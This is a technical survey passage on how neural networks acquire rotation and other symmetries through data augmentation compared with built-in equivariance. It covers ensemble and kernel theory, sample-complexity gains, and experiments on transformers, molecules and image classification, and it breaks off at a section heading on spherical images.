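A deep ensemble averages the predictions of networks that have the same architecture but different random starting weights. Gerken and Kessel (2024) prove in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* that when the training data is augmented with every transformation in a finite group, the average prediction of infinitely many, infinitely wide networks is equivariant at every step of training and for every input, including inputs unlike any training image. The individual networks are generally not equivariant.

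The proof uses the neural tangent kernel $\Theta(x,x')$, which measures how much a gradient step on the example $x'$ changes the output for $x$. In the limit of infinite width the kernel stays fixed during training, and for squared error it determines the average prediction completely. For a fully connected network, transforming both inputs leaves the kernel unchanged, so

$$\Theta(gx,x')=\Theta(x,g^{-1}x').$$

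With full augmentation, $g^{-1}x'$ is also a training image, and in an invariant task it has the same label as $x'$. Rotating the test image therefore only reorders the contributions of the training images and leaves their sum unchanged. This argument holds at any point in training, even for test images unlike the training data.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) gives a proof that covers networks of any width, not only infinitely wide ones, as well as any compact group and stochastic gradient descent with random augmentation. The proof requires a symmetric distribution of starting weights, such as the usual Gaussian, and an architecture that meets the earlier condition that transformed layers remain admissible. Augmented training treats $A$ and $gA$ in matching ways, so a symmetric distribution of weights stays symmetric. The ensemble must still have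 infinitely many members, because the theorem concerns the exact average.

Gerken and Kessel measured how much of the effect remains in finite ensembles. In one experiment, fully connected networks learned the energy of a 5×5 grid of magnetic spins, which stays the same when the grid is rotated by a quarter-turn. On random inputs far outside the training data, single networks' predictions varied across the four rotations by 82% of a typical energy. The average prediction of a large ensemble of wide networks varied by about 0.8%.

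In another experiment, convolutional networks learned to classify small pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset, augmented with 4, 8 or 16 evenly spaced rotations. The networks then classified handwritten digits, and the experiment measured how many of the rotated copies of each digit received the same class as the upright one.

| Method | Out of 4 rotations | Out of 8 | Out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
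| Augmentation, single network | 3.41 | 6.73 | 12.77 |
| Augmentation, ensemble of 100 | 3.85 | 7.72 | 15.24 |
| Built-in equivariance (steerable network) | 4.00 | 7.71 | 15.08 |
| Canonicalisation | 4.00 | 7.45 | 12.41 |

The network with built-in equivariance is perfectly equivariant to quarter-turns, but it loses its advantage at finer angles because of interpolation. The ensemble matches it at those angles but needs 100 training runs.

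*Ensembles provably learn equivariance* tests its conditions with ensembles of 1,000 small networks, trained on digits rotated by random quarter-turns. On greyscale photographs, which were not in the training data, the ensembles gave the same class to an average of 3.89 of the 4 orientations. The figure was 3.66 with lopsided filters, which violate the condition on the architecture, and starting weights that were not symmetric either. Even these ensembles seemed to become more invariant during training. This suggests that augmentation may make a distribution of weights more symmetric, as well as preserve existing symmetry, but no theorem yet shows that.

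*Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (Misof, Kessel and Gerken, 2024) shows that, in the infinite-width limit, averaging the kernel of an ordinary convolutional network over rotations gives the kernel of a group-convolutional network of the same depth. For squared error and small learning rates, ordinary networks trained with full augmentation therefore have the same average prediction as group-convolutional networks trained without it, at every training step and for every input. Finite ensembles trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 agreed approximately. Where the two approaches give different results in practice, the cause must be something this limit leaves out, such as finite width, incomplete augmentation, mismatched architectures or the use of one network instead of many.

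Bayesian neural networks can produce such an average with less computation. They learn a probability distribution over the weights and average the predictions of weights sampled from it, so one training run replaces an ensemble. In *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026) study variational inference, which restricts the distribution to a simple family, such as an independent Gaussian for each weight. They prove that if training starts from a symmetric prior, full augmentation keeps the distribution symmetric throughout, which makes the average prediction exactly equivariant. The family must be closed under the group, meaning that transforming a distribution in it gives another member. Independent Gaussians satisfy this if the group only permutes the weights.

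Dong and colleagues also bound the errors that arise in practice. The error from averaging over finitely many samples shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. If the prior is not symmetric, its effect on the achievable loss shrinks inversely with the number of training examples. They tried three ways of making the distribution more symmetric during training, and one of them, orbit expansion, improved both equivariance and overall performance on image classification.

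### How quickly a single network learns rotation

Most practitioners train one network from random weights, the case these theorems cover least. Shen and colleagues measured this case directly, on molecular tasks rather than images. They used the split described above to calculate the share of a model's held-out loss that comes from its failure to be equivariant. None of their three models is equivariant by design. One predicts the forces on atoms, one generates protein backbones, and one removes noise from three-dimensional density maps of molecules.

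In all three models, the share fell to about 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. In the density-map model, a three-dimensional convolutional network and the closest of the three to a vision model, it fell from 80% to 2%. The speed of the drop hardly depended on the size of the model or the dataset. With 950,000 training molecules, the force model's share reached its lowest point a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

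Shen and colleagues attribute this speed to the shape of the loss. They computed condition numbers, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, for a subset of each model's weights early in training. A high condition number slows gradient descent. The symmetry part of the loss had condition numbers 10 to 1,000 times lower than the rest, which made it much easier to minimise.

The equivariance error's share of the loss also depends on how large the rest of the loss is, so a small share does not necessarily mean a small error. In the density-map model, the share climbed back to between 5% and 10% by step 50,000 because the model kept improving at the main task while its equivariance error levelled off. Small datasets were a more serious exception. With only 500 or 5,000 training molecules, the force model's equivariance error itself grew as training continued.

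The force model also had less to learn, because its internal features are rotation-invariant by design and only its last layer breaks the symmetry. The density-map model had no such built-in invariance, and its internal features never became equivariant. When Shen and colleagues compared the features of a rotated molecule with the rotated features of the original, the median cosine similarity was 0.6, about the same as between different molecules. The density-map model's outputs nevertheless transformed almost correctly under rotation.

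### Which symmetries a transformer learns, and how

Rotation may be an unusually easy case. In October 2026, Santos-Escriche and colleagues compared many symmetries in a small transformer that classifies point clouds (sets of points in three-dimensional space) and has two blocks, one attention head per block and no positional encoding. They varied the number of augmented views of each training example and used two datasets, ModelNet10, which contains ten kinds of object, and a synthetic set of five shape classes that differ in topology, such as the number of holes. Stretching and shearing don't change a shape's topology, so every symmetry in the study was valid for the synthetic classes.

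The transformer needed few views to learn symmetries that preserve angles, such as shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale. It had much more trouble with general linear transformations, which can shear an object or stretch it in one direction. Even with many views, its accuracy on these was lower and its invariance error higher.

On ModelNet10, shifts and changes of scale needed the fewest views, and rotations and reflections needed more. Combinations, such as rotation with shifts, were harder to learn than any of their components. Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest that this is a problem of coverage and optimisation. Rotations and shifts in space each have three degrees of freedom, so their combination has six, and the same number of random views covers it far more sparsely. The network also has to satisfy both symmetries with the same attention layers.

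They then looked inside the trained transformers for the computations that produce invariance. For rotation, the important quantity is the attention score between two points $x_i$ and $x_j$, which is proportional to

$$x_i^\top B\,x_j,\qquad B=W_QW_K^\top,$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys. If $B$ is a multiple of the identity, the score is an inner product, and rotation leaves it unchanged. The condition can be weaker than that, because the softmax depends only on the differences between the scores in a row. In a transformer trained with 16 rotated views per object, the attention maps of unseen objects barely changed as the objects turned.

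For shifts, the transformer constructed relative coordinates. All the points in a cloud tended to attend to a single landmark point, often the same one after a shift. A transformer block adds the output of attention to its input through a residual connection, and this output pointed roughly opposite to the input, as it would if the block were subtracting the landmark. Subtraction removes the shift because points at 3 and 5 on a line have the same difference as points at 13 and 15. Without the residual connections, the model could no longer be both invariant and accurate.

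Scale invariance came mainly from layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from each point's feature vector and divides the result by its standard deviation, so multiplying all the features by a constant has almost no effect. The residual connection bypasses this step and carries the original scale forward, but the transformer learned to make the attention output larger than the residual, which reduced the residual's influence.

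These invariances also held for transformations larger than those in the training views. Similar mechanisms appeared when the output had to rotate with the object, as in predicting which way a surface faces at each point. The attention maps stayed nearly constant while the value vectors rotated with the object. The value matrix did not commute with every rotation, which exact equivariance for all inputs would require, so the symmetry seems to hold only approximately and only for inputs like those in the data.

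The evidence for these mechanisms comes from activation patterns and simplified models. Santos-Escriche and colleagues have not yet intervened in a full transformer to confirm that it depends on these mechanisms, and they have not tested images. An image transformer receives pixel values rather than coordinates, so it has no direct counterpart to the inner products between points.

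## How many examples should a known symmetry save, according to theory?

In simple models, a symmetry group of size $|G|$ can reduce the number of training examples needed by a factor of up to about $|G|$. Linear regression on small images shows where this factor comes from, and that augmentation can give the same reduction as constraining the model to respect the symmetry.

### Sixty-four weights or sixteen

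Suppose we want to predict a number, such as how much dye a piece of tissue has absorbed, from an 8×8 image. The model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so $f(x)=w^\top x$. Each label is the sum given by the true weights, plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Rotating the image by a quarter-turn does not change the true answer.

A quarter-turn moves every pixel of an 8×8 grid, so the 64 pixels fall into 16 orbits of four, such as the four corners. A linear model is invariant only if it gives all four pixels in an orbit the same weight, which leaves 16 free weights instead of 64.

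Least squares picks the weights that minimise the total squared error on the training examples. Without noise, 64 varied examples are enough to determine the ordinary model's 64 weights, and 16 are enough for the constrained model's 16. With noise, each free weight also fits some of the noise, which adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to the expected squared error on new images when the number of examples $n$ is large. This adds up to about $64\sigma^2/n$ for the ordinary model and $16\sigma^2/n$ for the constrained one.

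If the pixels are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and equal variance, there is an exact formula for a model with $d$ free weights and more than $d+1$ examples:

$$\text{error}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}.$$

This gives $64\sigma^2/(n-65)$ for the ordinary model and $16\sigma^2/(n-17)$ for the constrained one. To match an ordinary fit to $n$ examples, the constrained model therefore needs $n/4+0.75$ examples, just over a quarter as many.

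One could also fit the ordinary model and then average its weights over the four turns. Averaging removes the noise in the 48 directions that cancel and leaves an error of $16\sigma^2/(n-65)$. The table gives all three errors in units of $\sigma^2$.

| Examples | Ordinary fit | Ordinary fit, then averaged | Constrained fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4.27 | 1.07 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
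| 1,000 | 0.068 | 0.017 | 0.016 |

Averaging after the fit is nearly as good as the constraint when there is plenty of data, but four times worse with 80 examples. The ordinary fit must then estimate 64 weights from barely enough data, and averaging removes only part of the error.

### Augmentation finds the same sixteen weights

When the ordinary 64-weight model is trained on all four turns of every image, the augmented loss is, as before, the same for weights $w$ and their three rotated versions. So if $w$ minimises the loss, the rotated versions do too. Squared error is convex in $w$, so the average of these four minimisers is also a minimiser, and it has equal weights within each orbit. If the minimiser is unique, it must be this symmetric solution.

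When the weights are symmetric, the model makes the same prediction for all four copies of an image, so the augmented loss equals the original loss. Training with augmentation therefore minimises the same loss over the same 16 numbers as training the constrained model. If there are too few examples for a unique solution, the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights is still unique, and the same argument applies to it.

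A two-pixel example is enough to check this. Let the true weights be (1, 1), and let the training images be (2, 0) with label 3 and (1, 1) with label 1. Noise has raised the first label by one and lowered the second by one. The ordinary fit reproduces both labels exactly with weights (1.5, −0.5), while the constrained fit gives (1, 1). Adding the mirrored copies (0, 2) and (1, 1) to the training set and fitting two free weights also gives (1, 1).

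This argument does not apply to the two-pixel network with a squared output, discussed earlier, because its loss was not convex in its weights. In a linear model, using the symmetry gives the same fourfold saving whether it is built in or learned through augmentation, though the augmented fit has to process four times as many images.

### A strict benefit for any predictor

Much of the older theory compared worst-case bounds, but a lower bound does not prove that the invariant model does better on a given task, since ordinary training might find an invariant predictor anyway. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) calculated the benefit exactly in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*. They prove that the split of squared error described earlier, into the error of the orbit-averaged predictor and the spread around it, also holds for the error on new, unaugmented images. Averaging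 reduces the error by the amount of that spread, so it helps every predictor that is not already invariant.

The proof assumes that the target has the symmetry, that the noise has mean zero and is independent of the image, and that every transformed version of an image is as likely as the original. Tissue slices come close to meeting the last assumption, but everyday photographs do not meet it for rotation because most are upright.

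The result covers deep networks as well as linear models, and a similar one holds for equivariant targets. But it doesn't give the number of examples a symmetry saves. If augmentation has already made a network nearly invariant, the spread is close to zero and there is little left to gain.

For least squares with Gaussian inputs, Elesedy and Zaidi do connect the benefit to the number of examples. When $n>d+1$, averaging reduces the expected error by

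$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\dim A}{n-d-1},$$

where $A$ is the space of linear functions that average to zero over the group. For quarter-turns of an 8×8 image, $\dim A$ is 48, which accounts for the difference between the first two columns of errors in the table.

They also give a formula for fewer examples than weights, where least squares takes the smallest weights that fit the data. With 32 noise-free examples, the ordinary fit misses half of the target's variance, and averaging that fit reduces the missed share to about 32%. The constrained fit needs only 16 examples to reach zero error. Averaging a finished model can therefore leave much more error than imposing the symmetry during training.

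Two of their examples show that the size of the group does not by itself determine the benefit. The group that flips the sign of one input has two elements and removes one of the $d$ weights, while the group of all reorderings of the inputs removes all but one weight. With 64 inputs, the reordering group has $64!$ elements, about $10^{89}$, but the saving for a linear model is only a factor of 64.

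### Why the factor approaches the size of the group

For linear models, the saving can be less than a factor of $|G|$ because some pixels have small orbits. The eight symmetries of the square divide the 64 pixels of an 8×8 image into ten orbits rather than eight, since a pixel on a diagonal has only four distinct positions. The saving is therefore a factor of 64/10, or 6.4.

More flexible models come closer to an eightfold saving. A quadratic model has a weight for each product of two pixels, and a cubic model has one for each product of three. The symmetries rarely map such a product to itself, so nearly all of these products have eight distinct versions.

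| Features | Number of features | Orbits under the eight symmetries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | 64 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Products of two pixels | 2,080 | 288 | 7.2 |
| Products of three pixels | 45,760 | 5,806 | 7.9 |

Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, turn this kind of counting into a theorem about kernel ridge regression. A kernel $K(x,x')$ is a measure of similarity between two inputs, and the method predicts a label from a weighted sum of an input's similarities to the training examples, with a penalty on complicated functions. An invariant kernel averages the similarity over the group:

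$$K_G(x,x')=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}K(gx,x').$$

The theorem assumes that the inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere, the group reorders their coordinates, and the target is invariant and sufficiently smooth. Bietti and colleagues break functions on the sphere into polynomials of increasing degree and show that the fraction that is invariant approaches $1/|G|$ as the degree rises. With more data the method can fit higher degrees, so the gain increases with the sample size. The error bound for the invariant kernel with $n$ examples matches the bound for the ordinary kernel with $n/\nu$ examples, where $\nu$ falls towards $1/|G|$ as $n$ grows. Bietti and colleagues also prove that, under the same assumptions, no method can improve on a gain of this order in the limit.

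The theorem compares the invariant kernel with an ordinary kernel trained without augmentation. If the ordinary kernel is instead trained on every transformed copy of each example, it gives the same predictor as the invariant kernel, provided the group preserves similarities, so that $K(gx,gx')=K(x,x')$. This follows from the same convexity argument as for the linear model.

*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods* (Elesedy, 2021) extends the strict benefit of averaging to kernel ridge regression. An effective dimension replaces the dimension of $A$. It measures how much of the kernel's variation cancels under averaging. The guaranteed benefit grows with the effective dimension and with the noise, and shrinks roughly as $1/n$.

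A known symmetry can save many examples and still improve accuracy only slightly. If we know only that the target's output changes at most in proportion to the change in its input, Bietti and colleagues' bound on the squared error falls only as $n^{-2/(d+1)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of input coordinates. With 64 coordinates, four times as many examples reduce the bound by about 4%.

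### Continuous groups also lower the dimension

Since a continuous group is infinite, a factor of $|G|$ cannot describe its benefit. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, instead treat each orbit as a single point. Let $\mathcal M$ be the space of possible inputs, which they take to be a smooth, closed surface of any dimension, and let $\mathcal M/G$ be the space of its orbits. If the target has $s$ derivatives, the error of kernel ridge regression with an invariant kernel is proportional to

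$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal M/G)}{n}\right)^{s/(s+d/2)},$$

where $d$ is the dimension of $\mathcal M/G$. They prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

If $G$ is finite and every element except the identity moves some point of $\mathcal M$, the orbit space has the same dimension $d$ as $\mathcal M$ and $1/|G|$ of its volume. Dividing the volume by $|G|$ has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples $n$ by $|G|$. A continuous group also lowers $d$, which changes how fast the error falls as $n$ grows.

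A function on the surface of a globe that does not change when the globe spins on its axis depends only on latitude, so the dimension drops from two to one. If the function has two derivatives, the exponent rises from 2/3 to 4/5. To reduce the error tenfold, a model that ignores the symmetry needs about 32 times as many examples, while an invariant one needs about 18 times.

Rotation in the image plane has one degree of freedom, so it lowers the dimension by at most one. Rotation in space has three and can lower it by three. This reduction matters most when the inputs vary in only a few independent ways. If they vary in hundreds of ways, losing one to three dimensions hardly changes the exponent.

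### Where the factor fails

The gain of $|G|$ for kernels is a large-sample result, and some groups reach it much more slowly than others. Bietti and colleagues show that the speed depends on how many input coordinates the transformations move. A cyclic shift moves every coordinate, and the number of extra polynomials it leaves unchanged quickly becomes negligible as the degree $k$ rises. Swapping just two coordinates leaves many more unchanged, and their share falls only as $1/k$.

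In one experiment, the inputs had 12 coordinates, divided into blocks that could each be shifted cyclically. Six blocks of two coordinates give a group of 64 elements, and two blocks of six give a group of 36. The improvement appeared later for the group of 64, even though that group should eventually give the larger gain.

A smooth function already gives similar outputs for an image and a copy rotated by one degree, so the copy adds little information. Using 360 one-degree rotations instead of four quarter-turns makes the group 90 times larger, but it probably won't save 90 times as many examples.

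If the target is not quite symmetric, the constraint introduces an error that more data cannot remove. In the 64-weight model, let $b$ be the mean squared size of the part of the target that breaks the symmetry. The constrained error is then about $b+16\sigma^2/n$, compared with $64\sigma^2/n$ for the ordinary fit, so the constraint helps only while $n$ is below about $48\sigma^2/b$. If $b$ is 1% of the noise variance, this limit is about 4,800 examples. Full augmentation has the same limit because it produces the same weights.

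Assuming only that the target is stable, meaning that small deformations of the input change the output only slightly, can still save data. Bietti and colleagues study this case by averaging the kernel over a set of such deformations, which need not form a group. The number of deformations grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, and so can the eventual gain. However, their deformations are small rearrangements of coordinates along a line, which only roughly resemble the smooth distortions of a real image.

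The largest gap in the theory concerns finite networks trained by gradient descent. Unlike a kernel, which fixes its measure of similarity before training, a network learns its features from the data. The infinite-width results described earlier connect the two, but none of these theorems gives the factor by which a known symmetry reduces the number of examples that a single network of ordinary size needs. Researchers therefore have to measure that saving experimentally.

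### How many transformed copies are enough?

The equivalence between augmentation and constraint assumed that training used every transformation. This is easy with four quarter-turns but impossible with all the reorderings of a large point cloud. Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, study what happens when training applies a random set $S$ of transformations to every example.

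They study projection estimators, which express a function as a weighted sum of $r$ fixed basis functions and estimate each weight by a simple average over the data. If $r_{\text{inv}}$ is the dimension of the invariant functions among them, the expected error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{r_{\text{inv}}}{n}+\frac{r}{n|S|}.$$

The second term is the error added by using only part of the group. It becomes no larger than the first once $|S|$ reaches about $r/r_{\text{inv}}$, after which more copies reduce the error by at most a constant factor. The group's size does not appear in this threshold.

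For quarter-turns of an 8×8 image, $r/r_{\text{inv}}$ is 64/16, or four, so partial augmentation saves almost nothing over using all four rotations. It saves far more when the target is unchanged by any reordering of the 64 inputs, because $r_{\text{inv}}$ is then 1 and about 64 random reorderings are enough, out of roughly $10^{89}$ possible ones.

This is because only noise makes a fit to invariant data depart from symmetry. Averaging over $|S|$ random transformations divides the expected squared size of that departure by $|S|$, and the departure only has to shrink to the size of the error remaining in the symmetric part. Making one random set work for every target in the class requires an extra logarithmic factor.

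Projection estimators are linear in the data, so augmenting the training set has exactly the same effect as averaging the trained predictor over $S$. Neural networks lack this property, and their training usually draws new transformations on every pass. The threshold $r/r_{\text{inv}}$ therefore helps explain why a few copies can be enough, but it is not a rule for choosing how many to use.

Exact invariance requires averaging over many more transformed copies of an input than approximate invariance does. In *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2025) count how many copies are needed to make every function in a class symmetric. For a sufficiently rich class, exact symmetry requires all $|G|$ copies. For example, if a function reads only the top-left pixel, averaging it over three of the four quarter-turns gives a function of three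 corners, and turning the image can still change its value.

A number of copies proportional to $\log|G|/\varepsilon$ is enough to reduce the squared asymmetry of every function to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its original size. A random set shrinks each kind of asymmetry on average, and the logarithm comes from requiring one set to shrink all of them at once. For the 3.6 million orderings of ten objects and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the constants in this bound give about 400 copies.

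The guarantee is of little use for small groups. For 100 rotations and the same $\varepsilon$, it requires about 120 copies, more than the group contains. Random sets can do better than the guarantee. In an illustration by Tahmasebi and Weber, averaging over five of 100 rotations makes a lopsided function look nearly round. But the groups most often built into vision models have four or eight elements, so averaging over the whole group is practical anyway.

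The requirement of $|G|$ copies also applies only to averaging with fixed weights. Tying the weights of the linear model makes it exactly invariant without any copies, which is a real argument for building the symmetry in when the group is large and the application needs exact symmetry. The results on partial augmentation make this argument much weaker for applications that need only accuracy.

Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, take an approach that applies to any learning algorithm, including a neural network, as long as its loss does not vary too wildly. They bound the generalisation gap, the difference between the error on new data and the error on the augmented training set. For $n$ examples and $|S|$ random transformations, the bound has three parts:

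- **Distribution shift:** how much the augmented images differ from the original ones, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
- **Dependence on the training data:** how much information the trained weights contain about the particular examples, divided by $n$ under a square root.
- **Dependence on the transformations:** how much information the weights contain about the particular transformations drawn, divided by $|S|$ under a square root.

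All three depend on what Bouyahia and colleagues call the group diameter, the farthest a transformation can move an input. Small transformations keep the augmented images realistic but do little to stop the model from memorising its examples. Larger ones do more to prevent this, but they can change the data too much, as when a half-turn makes a 6 look like a 9. In experiments on MNIST and FashionMNIST with small rotations and shifts, the bound changed in step with the measured gap.

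The bound can be very loose, though. Suppose all the original images are upright, no turned image could be mistaken for an upright one, and augmentation rotates images by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° equally often. The divergence is then $\ln 4$, and for a loss between 0 and 1 the first part of the bound alone is 0.83, however many examples there are. The bound helps explain why moderate augmentation often works best, but it doesn't estimate how many examples a symmetry saves.

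## What do head-to-head experiments show about data requirements?

In experiments on networks of ordinary size, built-in equivariance clearly outperforms augmentation in some cases and does worse in others, and the gap sometimes closes as the training set grows. These results don't give a single figure to compare with the theoretical factor of $|G|$.

### What a fair comparison has to match

An experimenter usually cannot match an equivariant network and an ordinary one on both parameters and computation. Suppose a layer of a group-convolutional network for quarter-turns applies each of its 16 filters, of 3×3 pixels, in four orientations, and so turns 64 input maps into 64 output maps. It has 16 × 64 × 9 = 9,216 weights. An ordinary layer with the same numbers of maps does the same amount of arithmetic but has 36,864 weights. Doubling the width of the equivariant network gives its layer 36,864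 weights too, but the layer then does four times as much arithmetic as the ordinary one.

A network trained with augmentation sees a new version of each image on every pass through the data, so it may need more passes before it stops improving. A short training schedule can therefore favour a network with equivariance built into its architecture.

Both networks also need equal tuning, since layer sizes that suit one may not suit the other. Gerken, Carlsson and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariance versus Augmentation for Spherical Images*, generated 20 random architectures for each type and size of network and kept the best of each 20.

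The last condition is that both networks combine information from the same orientations at test time. An equivariant classifier that pools over four orientations in effect processes the image in all four. An ordinary network can do the same through orbit averaging, which means running it on the image in each orientation and averaging the outputs, but this takes four times the compute. If only one network combines orientations, the experiment partly measures the benefit of averaging.

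### A pattern with adjustable symmetry

Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested the predicted factor of $|G|$ on a task in which the size of the group can be changed. The inputs are points in a flat ring, and a point at angle $\theta$ is labeled 1 if $\cos(n\theta)>0$ and 0 otherwise. The points labeled 1 form a flower with $n$ petals. Rotating the flower by $360°/n$ leaves it unchanged, so its rotation group has $n$ elements.

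All the networks had two hidden layers and 1,185 weights. The equivariant version ran this network on all $n$ rotated copies of a point and averaged the outputs. A control version did the same with $n$ copies rotated by only 0.7 of the correct angle. Adly trained each version five times on sets of 50 to 6,400 points, with 5% of the labels wrong, and recorded the smallest set size at which at least three runs reached 80% accuracy.

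| Petals | No constraint | Correct group | Misaligned rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 800 |
| 4 | 200 | 50 | 800 |
| 6 | 800 | 100 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 200 | 6,400 |
| 12 | 6,400 | 400 | not reached |

Extra petals make the task harder for every network, so the useful measure is the ratio of the training-set sizes in the first two columns. If the saving is proportional to $|G|$, this ratio doubles whenever $n$ doubles, and a log-log plot of the ratio against $n$ has a slope of 1. The fitted slope, which Adly calls the relative exchange rate, was 1.28.

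That number is very uncertain. Its 95% interval is 0.92 to 2.05, assuming every entry in the table is exact, but each entry comes from five runs, and the training-set sizes double at each step. A smaller replication that also accounted for variation between runs gave a slope of about 0.5, with an interval of −0.63 to 1.72, which includes zero. In the replication, the slope also depended on the target accuracy, falling from 0.96 at 70% to 0.14 at 85%. A further run with more closely spaced training-set sizes was inconclusive. Adly describes this single-author study as exploratory and chose the relative rate after seeing that the planned measure did not work.

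The misaligned version shows that averaging over rotated copies does not help by itself. Turning the flower by 0.7 of the petal spacing changes the label of 60% of the points, so this network often averages over points from different classes. With three to eight petals, it needed 4 to 16 times as many examples as the unconstrained network. The statistical evidence is strongest for the difference between the correct and misaligned versions, where the interval for the difference in slopes is 0.79 to 3.26. The interval for the comparison between the misaligned and unconstrained networks includes zero, so only the point estimates support the finding that misalignment is worse than no constraint.

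Adly also trained a network with augmentation. In the main experiment, it never reached 80% with three or more petals. In the replication, averaging its outputs over the rotated copies at test time made it match the equivariant network exactly after every pass through the data.

Neither result is much evidence about ordinary augmentation, which computes a separate loss for each transformed copy. Adly's program instead averages the outputs over all the copies and then computes a single loss. This is the equivariant network's loss, so the exact match follows from the set-up. Training on the average probably also explains why the network failed without averaging, doing worse than even the unconstrained network, which saw no rotated copies. The training doesn't require the network to classify every copy correctly. If the correct label is 1 and a positive output means 1, outputs of 5 and −3 for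 two copies average to the correct answer, even though the second is wrong.

### How many photographs is an augmentation worth?

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, measured augmentation in units of real data. They used CINIC-10, a collection of about 200,000 small photographs in ten classes, and a ResNet-18. Training without augmentation on subsets of different sizes gave a reference curve of accuracy against dataset size. They then trained with augmentation and used the curve to find how many photographs an unaugmented network would need for the same accuracy. If $f_{\text{ref}}(n)$ and $f_{\text{aug}}(n)$ are the accuracies without and with augmentation on $n$ photographs, the augmentation is worth

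$$f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(f_{\text{aug}}(n)\big)-n$$

extra photographs. They kept the number of training steps fixed at 60,000 for every dataset size, so the larger datasets did not also get longer training.

The table shows results for 48,000 training photographs. A value of 2 means that the augmented network did as well as an unaugmented one trained on twice as many.

| Random augmentation | Equivalent dataset size |
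|---|---|
| Left–right flips | 1.88 |
| Crops (small shifts) | 2.59 |
| Left–right flips and crops | 3.79 |
| Upside-down flips | 1.25 |
| Colour changes | 0.93 |
| Blur | 0.76 |

Left–right flips helped as much as about 42,000 extra photographs, and flips combined with crops helped as much as about 134,000. The flip group has two elements, so the 1.88-fold data saving from flips is close to the twofold saving that the simple theory allows.

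Geiping and colleagues also replaced every training photograph with a flipped one. With left–right flips, the flipped photographs were nearly as useful as the originals (0.96). With upside-down flips, the 48,000 photographs were only as useful as about 2,400 originals (0.05). But mixing upside-down photographs with upright ones helped, as the table shows, so an augmentation can be useful even if its images look unlike the ones the network will be used on.

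These values depend on the test images as well as the training set. The factor for flips with crops was 1.94 instead of 3.79 when the test photographs came from CIFAR-10, which were processed slightly differently. The values also depend on the size of the dataset. A policy that mixes many kinds of distortion gave large gains on small datasets, but its benefit faded sooner than that of simple flips as more real photographs were added.

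### Augmentation as a regulariser

If augmentation helped only by teaching invariance, a network with the invariance built in should do just as well without augmentation. Geiping and colleagues tested this with three versions of ResNet-18 that were invariant to left-right flips and had the same number of weights. One used orbit averaging during both training and testing, another used canonicalisation, and the third used steerable filters.

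All three invariant networks beat an ordinary network trained without augmentation. On small and medium datasets, however, the ordinary network trained with random flips beat all three. The invariant networks caught up as the number of photographs grew.

Geiping and colleagues' explanation is that random augmentation also acts as a regulariser, which discourages the network from fitting accidental details of its training set. Without augmentation, gradients from different batches become more alike as the network memorises its examples, while new random views keep the gradients varied. Earlier research had linked this kind of noise to flat minima (weight settings where small changes hardly increase the loss), and flat minima to better accuracy on new data.

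One experiment varied how a ResNet-18 received flipped and cropped views of CIFAR-10, to separate the effect of noise from that of the extra images. Its measure of flatness was how far the weights could move in a random direction before the loss on the original images reached 1, with distances scaled to the size of the filters. A larger distance means a flatter minimum.

| How training presents the views | Gradient noise at the end | Flatness |
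|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| New random views | 24.7 | 16.3 |
| New random views, several per image in each batch | 15.7 | 11.9 |
| Four fixed views per image | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| Four fixed views per image, all in the same batch | 10.3 | 8.2 |

Only the first kind of augmentation in the table, which spreads new views across batches, made the minimum much flatter. Averaging over four fixed views in each batch made it sharper than training without augmentation did. The flattening therefore seems to come from random sampling rather than just from having more versions of each image. The linear and kernel results that equate augmentation with a constraint leave out this effect because they average over the whole group.

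The explanation also fits how the invariant networks caught up. Larger datasets produced flatter minima even without augmentation, and at the largest sizes all the training methods reached similar flatness. But the evidence is correlational, because Geiping and colleagues changed the sampling and observed both flatness and accuracy. Something else about the sampling could have caused the gain.

A separate experiment gives more direct evidence that augmentation does more than teach a relevant symmetry. The researchers took one photograph from each of ten classes, rotated it by many angles, and trained a network to identify the original photograph. The test set contained no flipped or cropped images, since rotation alone cannot produce them. Augmenting with either flips or crops still improved accuracy, and crops improved it a great deal.

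Augmentation also did unexpectedly well on small datasets in an experiment on molecules. In *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization*, Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht (2025) made a network equivariant by giving each atom its own coordinate frame, which rotates with the molecule. They then gave all the atoms the same random frame, which amounts to data augmentation, and kept the architecture and training settings the same. The equivariant version's error fell faster as the training set grew, but the augmented version was sometimes more accurate on the smallest training sets. Regularisation might explain this too, although they did not test for it.

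These results complicate the usual advice to build in a symmetry when data is scarce. The constraint reduces what the network has to learn, but networks also benefit most from regularisation when the dataset is small.

### Classification and segmentation on a sphere

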